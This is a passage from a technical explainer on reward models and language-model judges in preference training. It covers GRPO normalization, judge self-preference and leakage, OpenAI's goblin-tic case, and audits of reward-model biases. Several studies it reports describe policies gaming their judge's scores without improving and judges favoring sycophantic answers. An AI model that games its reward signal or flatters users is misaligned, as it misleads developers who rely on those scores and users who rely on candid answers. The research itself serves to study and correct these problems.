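| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.4 |
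| Tulu 3 70B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.3 |

Model size helps, but the starting model matters as much. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matches a Llama model ten times larger. Data also matters, since the Qwen model scored 62.4 with one dataset alone and 56.0 with the other.

Training a Tulu-based model for three epochs instead of one raised its Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2 at a low learning rate, but lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1 at a rate about seven times higher. The drop could have occurred because the network memorized arbitrary preferences between good answers, but the team did not test that explanation.

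A reward model with a good Ties score may still fail to match people's preferences on open-ended requests. INF-ORM, QRM-Gemma and the two Skywork-Gemma models all score between 82 and 86 on Ties, yet the scores they gave Jiang and colleagues' pairs had little correlation with people's preferences. The Ties prompts have answers that are clearly right or wrong, which a reward model can learn from facts alone, but facts don't help it compare two metaphors about time.

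Passing the margin test doesn't guarantee variety either, because the test compares reward gaps only with one another, not with β. The passing model above scores red 0.2 higher than violet. If both are equally likely under the reference model, the target distribution makes red about 7 times as likely as violet at β = 0.1, and about 485 million times as likely at β = 0.01.

### Group normalization can turn a trivial gap into a large one

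Some training algorithms enlarge small gaps before β has any effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer with the rest of its group. In its standard form, it divides the difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

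Two groups of four answers show the effect of the division:

| Scores | Difference from the mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00, 8.01, 7.99, 8.00 | 0, 0.01, −0.01, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 8, 9, 7, 8 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a group of two answers, only the order of the scores affects the advantages. The better answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between their scores. The policy therefore trains as hard on a difference of 0.01 as on a difference of 1.

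The division also weakens the KL penalty, because GRPO applies the penalty separately and doesn't divide it. As with temperature calibration, dividing the scores by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. If β is 0.1, its effective value is about 0.07 for the second group and 0.0007 for the first. The division matters most late in training. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt become similar in quality and their scores move closer together. The updates would normally shrink as well, but the division keeps them the same size, so error in the scores accounts for more and more of each update.

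Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe this by writing each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If quality varies within a group with a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance in scores. If quality also has a standard deviation of 0.1, noise makes up half. If the answers are equally good, all of the variance is noise. The division scales the advantages to the same overall size in all three cases.

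*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves that for a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the practical consequence in image generation, where reward models often give the images in a group nearly identical scores. The policy optimized those meaningless differences until it was exploiting the reward model's flaws, which the paper calls "illusory advantage". In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), GRPO made models overconfident when they had to predict the probabilities of random outcomes, but removing the division by the rewards' standard deviation kept their predictions calibrated.

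### Training without the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean score from each answer's score, without then dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO, which also removes a division by answer length. They were training models on mathematics, where a checker gives each answer 1 or 0, and they objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) confirms that this division changes the objective and that subtracting the mean does not.

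Dividing by the standard deviation causes limited distortion when scores are either 1 or 0. In a group of eight answers with one wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for an even split, so the division increases the first group's weight relative to the second by a factor of about 1.5. If all eight answers are correct, every difference from the mean is zero, so there is nothing to enlarge. But the standard deviation of scores from a learned reward model can be 0.01 or less without reaching zero, so the division can multiply errors in those scores by a hundred or more.

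Li and colleagues tested the change with a learned reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, sampling eight answers to each and scoring them with Athene-RM-8B. They then counted how many answers with different meanings the trained model gave to prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of per-prompt diversity. The model averaged 5.28 distinct answers before training. Afterwards the averages were:

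| Reward | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score only | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × difference in wording from the rest of the group | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning from the rest of the group | 3.35 | 5.49 |

With the ordinary quality score, dropping the division recovered only 0.20 of the 3.20 distinct answers that training had removed. Li and colleagues trained one model per method, so a difference that small could be due to chance. Most of the loss must have had other causes, such as real gaps between the scores or the sampling effects described above. The division mattered much more when the reward also included a measure of difference. Dropping it did not reduce quality. With the ordinary score, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference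 on mathematics problems scored 1 or 0.

Developers who want to keep the advantages on a stable scale can divide them by the standard deviation across a whole batch of prompts, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more common practice in reinforcement learning. If a batch consisted of the two groups of four above, its standard deviation around the group means would be 0.5. The largest advantages would be 0.02 in the first group and 2 in the second, so the trivial difference in the first group would remain small.

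A dead zone, which treats small score differences as ties, seems well suited to this problem, but it has to come before any normalization. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, standardizes the scores of attempts with the same outcome and then sets values close to zero to exactly zero. Which values count as close therefore depends on the spread of scores in the group, so 8.00, 8.01, 7.99 and 8.00 would be treated exactly like 8, 9, 7 and 8. A dead zone on the raw scores, as wide as the reward model's typical error, would turn the first four scores into ties and keep the differences among the other four.

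### Checking a reward model for false differences

A developer can measure the problem before training anything. For each of several dozen open-ended prompts, collect ten answers that people judge equally good and a few that they judge clearly bad. The ratings from Jiang and colleagues are one possible source of good answers, since an average over 25 people is fairly precise. Score all the answers with the reward model, and record two numbers for each prompt:

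- the spread, which is the highest score among the good answers minus the lowest
- the margin, which is the lowest score among the good answers minus the highest score among the bad ones

The spread tends to grow with the number of answers, so every prompt should have the same number of answers. A negative margin means that the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, and changing β won't fix this. If the margin is positive but smaller than the spread, the reward model fails the *RewardBench 2* margin test.

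The developer can also use the spread and the margin to find which values of β could work. Suppose the developer wants no good answer to be more than 3 times as likely as another, and every good answer to be at least 100 times as likely as any bad one. If the reference model finds all the answers equally likely, β must be at least spread / log 3 and at most margin / log 100. With a spread of 0.4 and a margin of 2.4, β can be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.52. With a spread of 1.0 and the same margin, β would have to be at least 0.91 and at most 0.52, so no value works and the scores have to change.

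In general, a suitable β exists only if the margin is at least 4.2 times the spread, a much stricter requirement than the *RewardBench 2* rule. If a developer has already chosen β = 0.1, the good answers must score within 0.11 of each other. Developers training with GRPO can also compare the standard deviation of the good answers' scores with that of each group's scores during training. Once a group's scores vary no more than those of equally good answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation mostly amplifies error.

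## Using a language model as the judge

Checking a reward model on a few dozen prompts takes hundreds of human judgments, and training one takes many thousands. Developers increasingly use a language-model judge instead, a model they prompt to compare or grade answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, say this approach greatly reduces annotation costs. They also list two known biases of these judges, which tend to favor their own text and answers in a particular position.

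### From verdicts to rewards

The simplest method replaces the labeler with the judge. The judge picks the better of two answers, and the developer uses its verdicts to train a reward model or to train the policy directly with DPO. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small example with DPO. The project sampled eight answers to each of 32 prompts and paired answers whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and gave the same verdict both times for 307 of 382 pairs. A first round of training on 89 pairs took 4.5 minutes on a GPU. The trained policy won 18 of 24 blind comparisons and lost 2, and its score for sounding like speech rose from 2.06 to 3.67.

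With this method, the judge's preferences influence each choice. If the judge tends to pick the response with a river metaphor when two responses are about equally good, a reward model trained on those choices will learn to score river metaphors higher, even on prompts outside the judge's comparisons.

A developer can also use the judge's output as the reward during reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) samples 16 answers to each prompt, arranges them in a ring and has the judge compare neighbors. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs. Each answer appears once first and once second, so a preference for one position cancels out. The forced ranking also guarantees that rewards differ within each group of 16.

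That guarantee is a drawback when the answers are equally good. Suppose the reward is the number of comparisons an answer wins, and the judge chooses at random. On average, 4 of the 16 answers win both comparisons and 4 lose both, so training favors some answers for no reason. The effects of random verdicts would largely cancel out over many steps, but a slight preference for rivers would keep pushing the policy toward rivers.

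Rubric grading breaks the judgment into criteria. A common formula, given by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe faults get negative weights. A rubric for the time metaphor might give 5 points for making sense, 3 for a concrete comparison and 2 for an image other than a river. A good river metaphor then earns 8 of the 10 points, or 0.8, while good metaphors that compare time to a thief or a glacier both score 1.0.

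True-or-false verdicts produce many such ties. Zhang and colleagues compared them with ratings from 0 to 10 and found that ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. Policies trained on ratings also had higher average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. But those tests measured only quality, and two equally good metaphors should tie.

A rubric makes part of the taste explicit in criteria and weights that anyone can read. The judge still has to interpret a criterion such as "vivid", and it has more freedom if it gives a single overall score for the whole rubric.

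### Self-preference and preference leakage

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over text from people or other models. This definition does not imply that the model has a concept of itself or that its preference is mistaken, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with objective answers to separate legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, but they sometimes preferred their own answers even when those were worse. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

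In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) also used criteria that a program can check. They measured how often the judge marked a failed criterion as met. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models, though such mistakes were few because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120b and ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 for the other ten judges. On an instruction-following test, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. Pairwise comparison produced much stronger self-preference than rubrics did.

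The preference extends to other models in the judge's family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's answers 9,312 times. To hold quality fixed, they compared the support a family's answers received from a judge in that family with the support the same answers received from the other judges. The judge from the same family gave 6.7 percentage points more support on average, and between 3.4 and 8.4 points more depending on the family. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better. With quality fixed, both families received 7.6 points more support from their own judges.

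In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a less direct relationship, in which the judge is related to the model that wrote a policy's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate student models on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students. Their leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. If two students each win 60% of comparisons under their own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is 20%.

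For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with another. For students of GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero, so leakage is common but not universal. The score also depended on how closely the judge and the teacher were related:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
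| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

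### Familiarity as the link

Judges may prefer their own outputs because they favor text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity under that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher evaluations to text with lower perplexity, whoever wrote it.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern across model families. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found that perplexity explained only part of a judge's choices, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4.

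If familiarity does affect the score, its effect on training has the same form as typicality bias in human labels. Write p_J(y) for the judge's own probability of an answer, q(y) for its quality and α for the weight on familiarity. With a reward of q(y) + α · log p_J(y), the target distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p_J(y)^(α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

A judge closely related to the reference model mostly makes that model's common answers more common, while a judge from another family shifts the policy toward answers the judge would typically write.

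A stronger version of the hypothesis is that the training that narrows a model's writing also narrows its taste as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, using versions saved at each stage of training. The models' stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. But no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to prefer the more predictable of two stories, though the data could not rule out an increase of about five points for the widest differences. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. Familiarity may therefore explain part of a judge's preference, but there is little evidence that preference training strengthens this effect.

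### Experiments that swap the judge

A biased judge does not necessarily produce a biased policy. To see whether it does, researchers can train the same starting model on the same prompts with different judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, using GRPO and identical rubrics. After training on medical questions with five different judges, the policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 0.257 before training. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much as the training with the weakest judge did. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, answer length differed even more:

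| Judge used in training | Average length in characters | Answers that reached 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97% |

*QUBRIC* (2026) also varied only the judge. Policies trained with the three judges were similar in quality, but Claude Sonnet rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it hit the token limit more often.

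Li and colleagues looked for a broader shift toward the judge's taste. They fine-tuned a model on human-written data, had GPT-4o and Gemini separately choose between pairs of answers, and trained one copy of the model on each judge's choices with DPO. The average leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a copy winning 52.6% of comparisons under its own judge and 47.4% under the other. That is much less than the 23.6% for students that imitated the judges' text. The 5.2% comes from a single pair of judges and averages scores of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other.

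The most tightly controlled experiment tested whether a judge can pass on a trait with no visible connection to the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small student models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the student's base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal, and the reward was the probability the judge gave to the list. They paired each run with a matching one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved measurably toward its judge's animal, although the lists never named it. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared.

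These shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7% between runs. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. The reward was also the judge's raw probability rather than a judgment of quality, so the result shows that a hidden preference can pass through scores, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

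A policy can also learn to get higher scores from its judge without becoming better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with Qwen3-4B as the judge quickly scored higher with that judge, but their scores from the stronger gpt-oss-120b rose only a little. Other policies in the study learned patterns that misled judges not used in their training.

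### Could shared judges make different developers' models alike?

The formula for familiarity suggests how this could happen. Suppose two developers start from different reference models but use the same judge, with α/β = 2 and all answers equal in quality:

| Answer | Judge's probability | Developer A, before → after | Developer B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 20% → 60% | 30% → 82% |
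| Thief | 30% | 50% → 37.5% | 20% → 14% |
| Glacier | 10% | 30% → 2.5% | 50% → 4% |

The chance that the two models give the same metaphor rises from 31% to 55%. Two different judges would produce the same convergence if rivers were the most familiar metaphor to both.

There is some evidence for each part of this argument. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers give similar answers. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" when describing an iPhone case. In *TaP* (2025), language model judges agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. The judge-swap experiments show that at least one preference, for length, passes easily from judges to a policy from another family.

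It is still an inference that shared judges cause the similarity between developers' models. A direct test would train several developers' starting models with one judge, train them again with different judges, and compare how similar the trained models are in each case. Liu and colleagues and *QUBRIC* varied the judge but not the starting model. Shared training data or synthetic text could produce the same pattern without a common judge.

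Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that much of the similarity comes from pretraining. They measured four models after each stage of training and found that answers to the same prompt were already very similar after fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any training on a reward. Later stages raised the similarity only modestly. The average similarity between answers was above 0.7 for most prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of convergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas score above 0.8.

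The paper's fine-tuning experiments are more persuasive. A Llama base model trained on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the tested topics or images, still had a favorite image for four of five topics. Adding one example with a topic's favorite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example with an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn it. If several developers' base models have the same favorites, their policies could converge without a judge, and a judge with the same favorites would add to the effect.

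### The case for judges

Despite these biases, judges can be a better source of reward than a trained reward model. *AIR* (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score four answers to each prompt and trained a policy with DPO on the resulting pairs. That policy scored 1.4 points higher on average than one trained on scores from a leading reward model, even though the reward model scored ten points higher than Llama on RewardBench. For creative writing, *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) found that a judge's 0-or-1 reward generally outperformed a trained reward model and required a much simpler pipeline.

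A developer can also change what a judge rewards by editing its instructions, without collecting new labels. The instructions can ask for originality, but the judge may not assess it reliably. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check that the base models had passed. One picked a scrambled version over the original story 87% of the time. All the trained judges passed when asked which story was better. These were small models, and larger judges may do better.

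Training against a judge's measure of variety can also inflate that judge's scores. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) used a Qwen model as the judge to reward mathematical solutions for using different approaches. Training did not improve the actual variety of approaches, but the Qwen judge gave the trained policy a diversity score of 1.66, while a GPT judge gave it 1.43. For policies that had not trained against Qwen, the GPT judge gave higher scores than the Qwen judge.

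A criterion that names the river lowers the reward for answers that use it, but the judge grades each answer separately, so the policy can still meet the criterion by using the glacier in every answer.

### Choosing and combining judges

Using a judge from a different family than the policy and any model that generated its training data avoids most self-preference and preference leakage. It does not remove biases that families share, such as a preference for length. Developers also rarely disclose their training data, so you can't easily be sure that two models are unrelated. Using human labels instead doesn't entirely remove a model's influence either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different value biases even when trained on the same preference data.

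A panel of judges reduces the errors that are peculiar to each one. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of K judges is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.6, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 68% of its original value, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 60%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds 0.3 to the score of a familiar metaphor, the average also rises by 0.3, and at β = 0.1 this multiplies the metaphor's probability relative to an equally good one by 20.

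Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges contributed more than the variety of families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel balanced by family.

Liu and colleagues found that training on the average of two judges' scores worked less well than training on the better judge alone. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores reached 0.307 on HealthBench, while policies trained on a single judge reached 0.296 and 0.338. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the averaged result to 0.347. Their method gives each of these answers the average reward of its group, so its advantage is zero. Strong disagreement could also mean that an answer is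 unusual and appeals to only some judges, in which case the method neither penalizes nor rewards it.

Style-controlled comparisons directly target biases that judges share. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* matched the lengths of the answers in each pair so that the judge couldn't choose by length. During reinforcement learning, a length penalty can also counter a judge's preference for long answers. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it reduced the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and slightly raised the HealthBench score. Judges can also favor an answer because of its position. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Showing each pair in both orders and counting it as a tie if the winner changes removes the effect of position, but also discards any real preference the judge had. None of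 these controls affects a preference for familiar ideas, since a familiar river metaphor and a less familiar glacier metaphor can have the same length, format and tone.

The judge that is most accurate on a fixed test does not always produce the best policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group during training. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy. The study therefore recommends choosing a judge by the policy it produces. A different judge should evaluate that policy for variety as well as quality.

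Human spot checks can reveal biases that every judge on a panel shares, but they work best for large ones. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, as large as the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. The two annotators in that study also gave the same label to only 66.5% of pairs. More labels would narrow the margin of error but would not expose a bias that people have too. Human labelers also tend to prefer familiar text, so a check that shows them one pair at a time could confirm the judge's preference for the river.

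## Finding the surface features a reward signal pays for

Checking one pair of answers at a time can also miss a habit that looks harmless in each answer but becomes tiresome across thousands. In the clearest public case, a series of OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful writing style. The same method of investigation works for other features.

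### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

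With GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose further, and OpenAI found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Each personality added instructions (a system prompt) before the conversation, and Nerdy's asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The mentions would have been spread more evenly if the word had simply become more popular in general.

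The company then looked for a training signal that could explain this. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that its models had written during reinforcement learning with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The comparison also did not control for other differences between the answers. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness.

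Developers applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the personality training and describes a feedback loop that can reinforce it. Some of the playful answers that earn high rewards contain a goblin, so the model writes more goblins. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

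The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query," as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

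This is one company's account of its own reward signal, and outsiders cannot inspect the data. But a controlled test on small open models supports the claim that such a habit can spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that always included the word "goblin". After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. When they added a KL penalty that preserved the model's behavior without a system prompt, the rate was 61.0% under the training prompt and 4.5% under the others.

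Earlier training also affected the spread. Averaged over three other training prompts, the goblin rate was 63.5 percentage points higher under the training prompt than elsewhere. The gap was only 4.8 points when the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt. Reused answers could have a similar effect by putting goblins into general fine-tuning data before the next round of personality training. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through demonstrations, not a reward.

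### Why a small bonus makes unrelated answers alike

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus δ to answers that mention a creature, and answers with and without one are otherwise equally good. The target distribution then multiplies the odds of a mention by exp(δ/β) on every prompt where the bonus applies. The table assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that mentions a creature in 0.1% of its answers.

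| Bonus | Equivalent preference for the creature version | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with a creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 148 | 13% |

A 175% rise is a factor of 2.75, so at this β a bonus of about 0.1 would be enough to produce it. (The actual bonus and β are not public.)

A preference for rivers makes answers to questions about time more alike. But a bonus for mentioning creatures applies equally to questions about databases and sourdough, so otherwise unrelated answers begin to share an image. A bonus of 0.5 raises the chance that answers to two unrelated prompts both mention a creature from one in a million to about one in 60. This reduces diversity across prompts, though 16 answers to a single prompt may look as varied as before, with about two of them mentioning a creature.

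Reusing answers as training data compounds the effect. If each new reference model copies the previous policy exactly and the same bonus applies, each round multiplies the odds of a creature appearing by the same factor. Even a bonus of 0.1 raises the share of answers with a creature from 0.1% to 13% in five rounds. The KL penalty cannot prevent this, because each round measures divergence from a reference model that already mentions creatures more often. Mixing in human-written text would slow the growth.

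The formula treats each prompt separately, so it does not explain why goblins spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones. After training, they made up 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem and 16.0% when it accepted the same one for all 64, though the second figure varied widely between runs. This difference almost disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

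The result concerns wrong answers, but the mechanism is general and applies to style too. Rewarding a response on one prompt makes it more likely on other prompts, and failing to reward it makes it less likely. The effect of a bonus can therefore accumulate if the bonus is consistent across prompts, whereas the effect of an occasional bonus would cancel out.

Checks of individual answers can easily miss this. At a rate of 2%, a reviewer who reads 100 answers sees about two creatures, and each may be charming. If raters slightly like them, the model's average quality score goes up. OpenAI notes that no failed evaluation or sudden change in a training metric pointed to the goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar problem from 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly validating. Standard evaluations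 and preference signals had missed the change.

### Testing one feature at a time

An audit starts with a list of candidate features. Some can come from user complaints, and a language model can suggest others after reading high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Many plausible suggestions turn out to be wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose reasons why one answer outscored another. They then checked whether adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. Even after the models were trained on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of their proposals passed both. Comparing existing answers, as in the goblin investigation, is therefore a good way to find candidates but not to confirm them.

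To confirm that a feature affects the reward, the auditor needs pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. For example, one answer might compare a computer's cache to a shelf by the door, and the other to a goblin guarding a shelf by the door. A language model can easily write such pairs, but it may also tidy the grammar or change the tone. One safeguard is to have the model add the feature to an answer, then remove it from the result, and to compare the two rewritten versions. Both versions then include the model's usual changes to grammar and tone. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used rewriting models from three companies for a similar reason.

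The reward model then scores both versions, and the auditor averages the difference:

bonus for the feature = average of [R(answer with it) − R(answer without it)]

The share of pairs in which the response with the feature scores higher is also worth recording, but it doesn't show how large the bonus is. The auditor should compute both numbers separately for each kind of prompt. The reward model that Wang and colleagues tested strongly favored lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts.

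People should judge the same pairs, because a bonus may reflect a real preference. If they choose the goblin version 55% of the time, the matching Bradley-Terry margin is 0.20. A bonus of 0.5 is then 0.3 too large, and at β = 0.1 the excess alone multiplies the odds of a goblin by 20. The justified 0.20 still multiplies them by 7, so someone also has to decide how often a harmless feature should appear. A language-model judge would be cheaper than people, but it may have the same biases as the reward model or be biased toward its own style.

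During training, the developer counts how many answers contain the feature, both on prompts where the reward applies and on prompts where it doesn't. Wu and colleagues recommend also counting the answers where the feature is unwarranted, since an answer about folklore may need to mention a goblin. They also advise comparing the rates with those in human writing of the same kind, and using separate samples to discover features and to test them. Rare features need large samples. In a sample of 1,000 answers, a rise from 0.1% to 0.27% is a change from one answer to about three, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 10,000, the same rise is a change from 10 answers to 27, which is less likely to be chance.

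### Five features compared with human preference

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, carried out a controlled audit of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature they used the double rewrite to build pairs of answers to 100 questions, and collected three human judgments per pair. They tested four reward models and three language-model judges. Their two measures were

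- skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of most people

A model's skew can match people's even when the model is badly miscalibrated. If the model and the human majority each prefer jargon in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, their skew is the same. But they disagree on every pair, so the model's miscalibration is 100%.

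The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A high skew was not always a fault. Models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, and the reward models' miscalibration for lists was only about 15%. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

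The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, labelers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The models seem to have amplified such patterns. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

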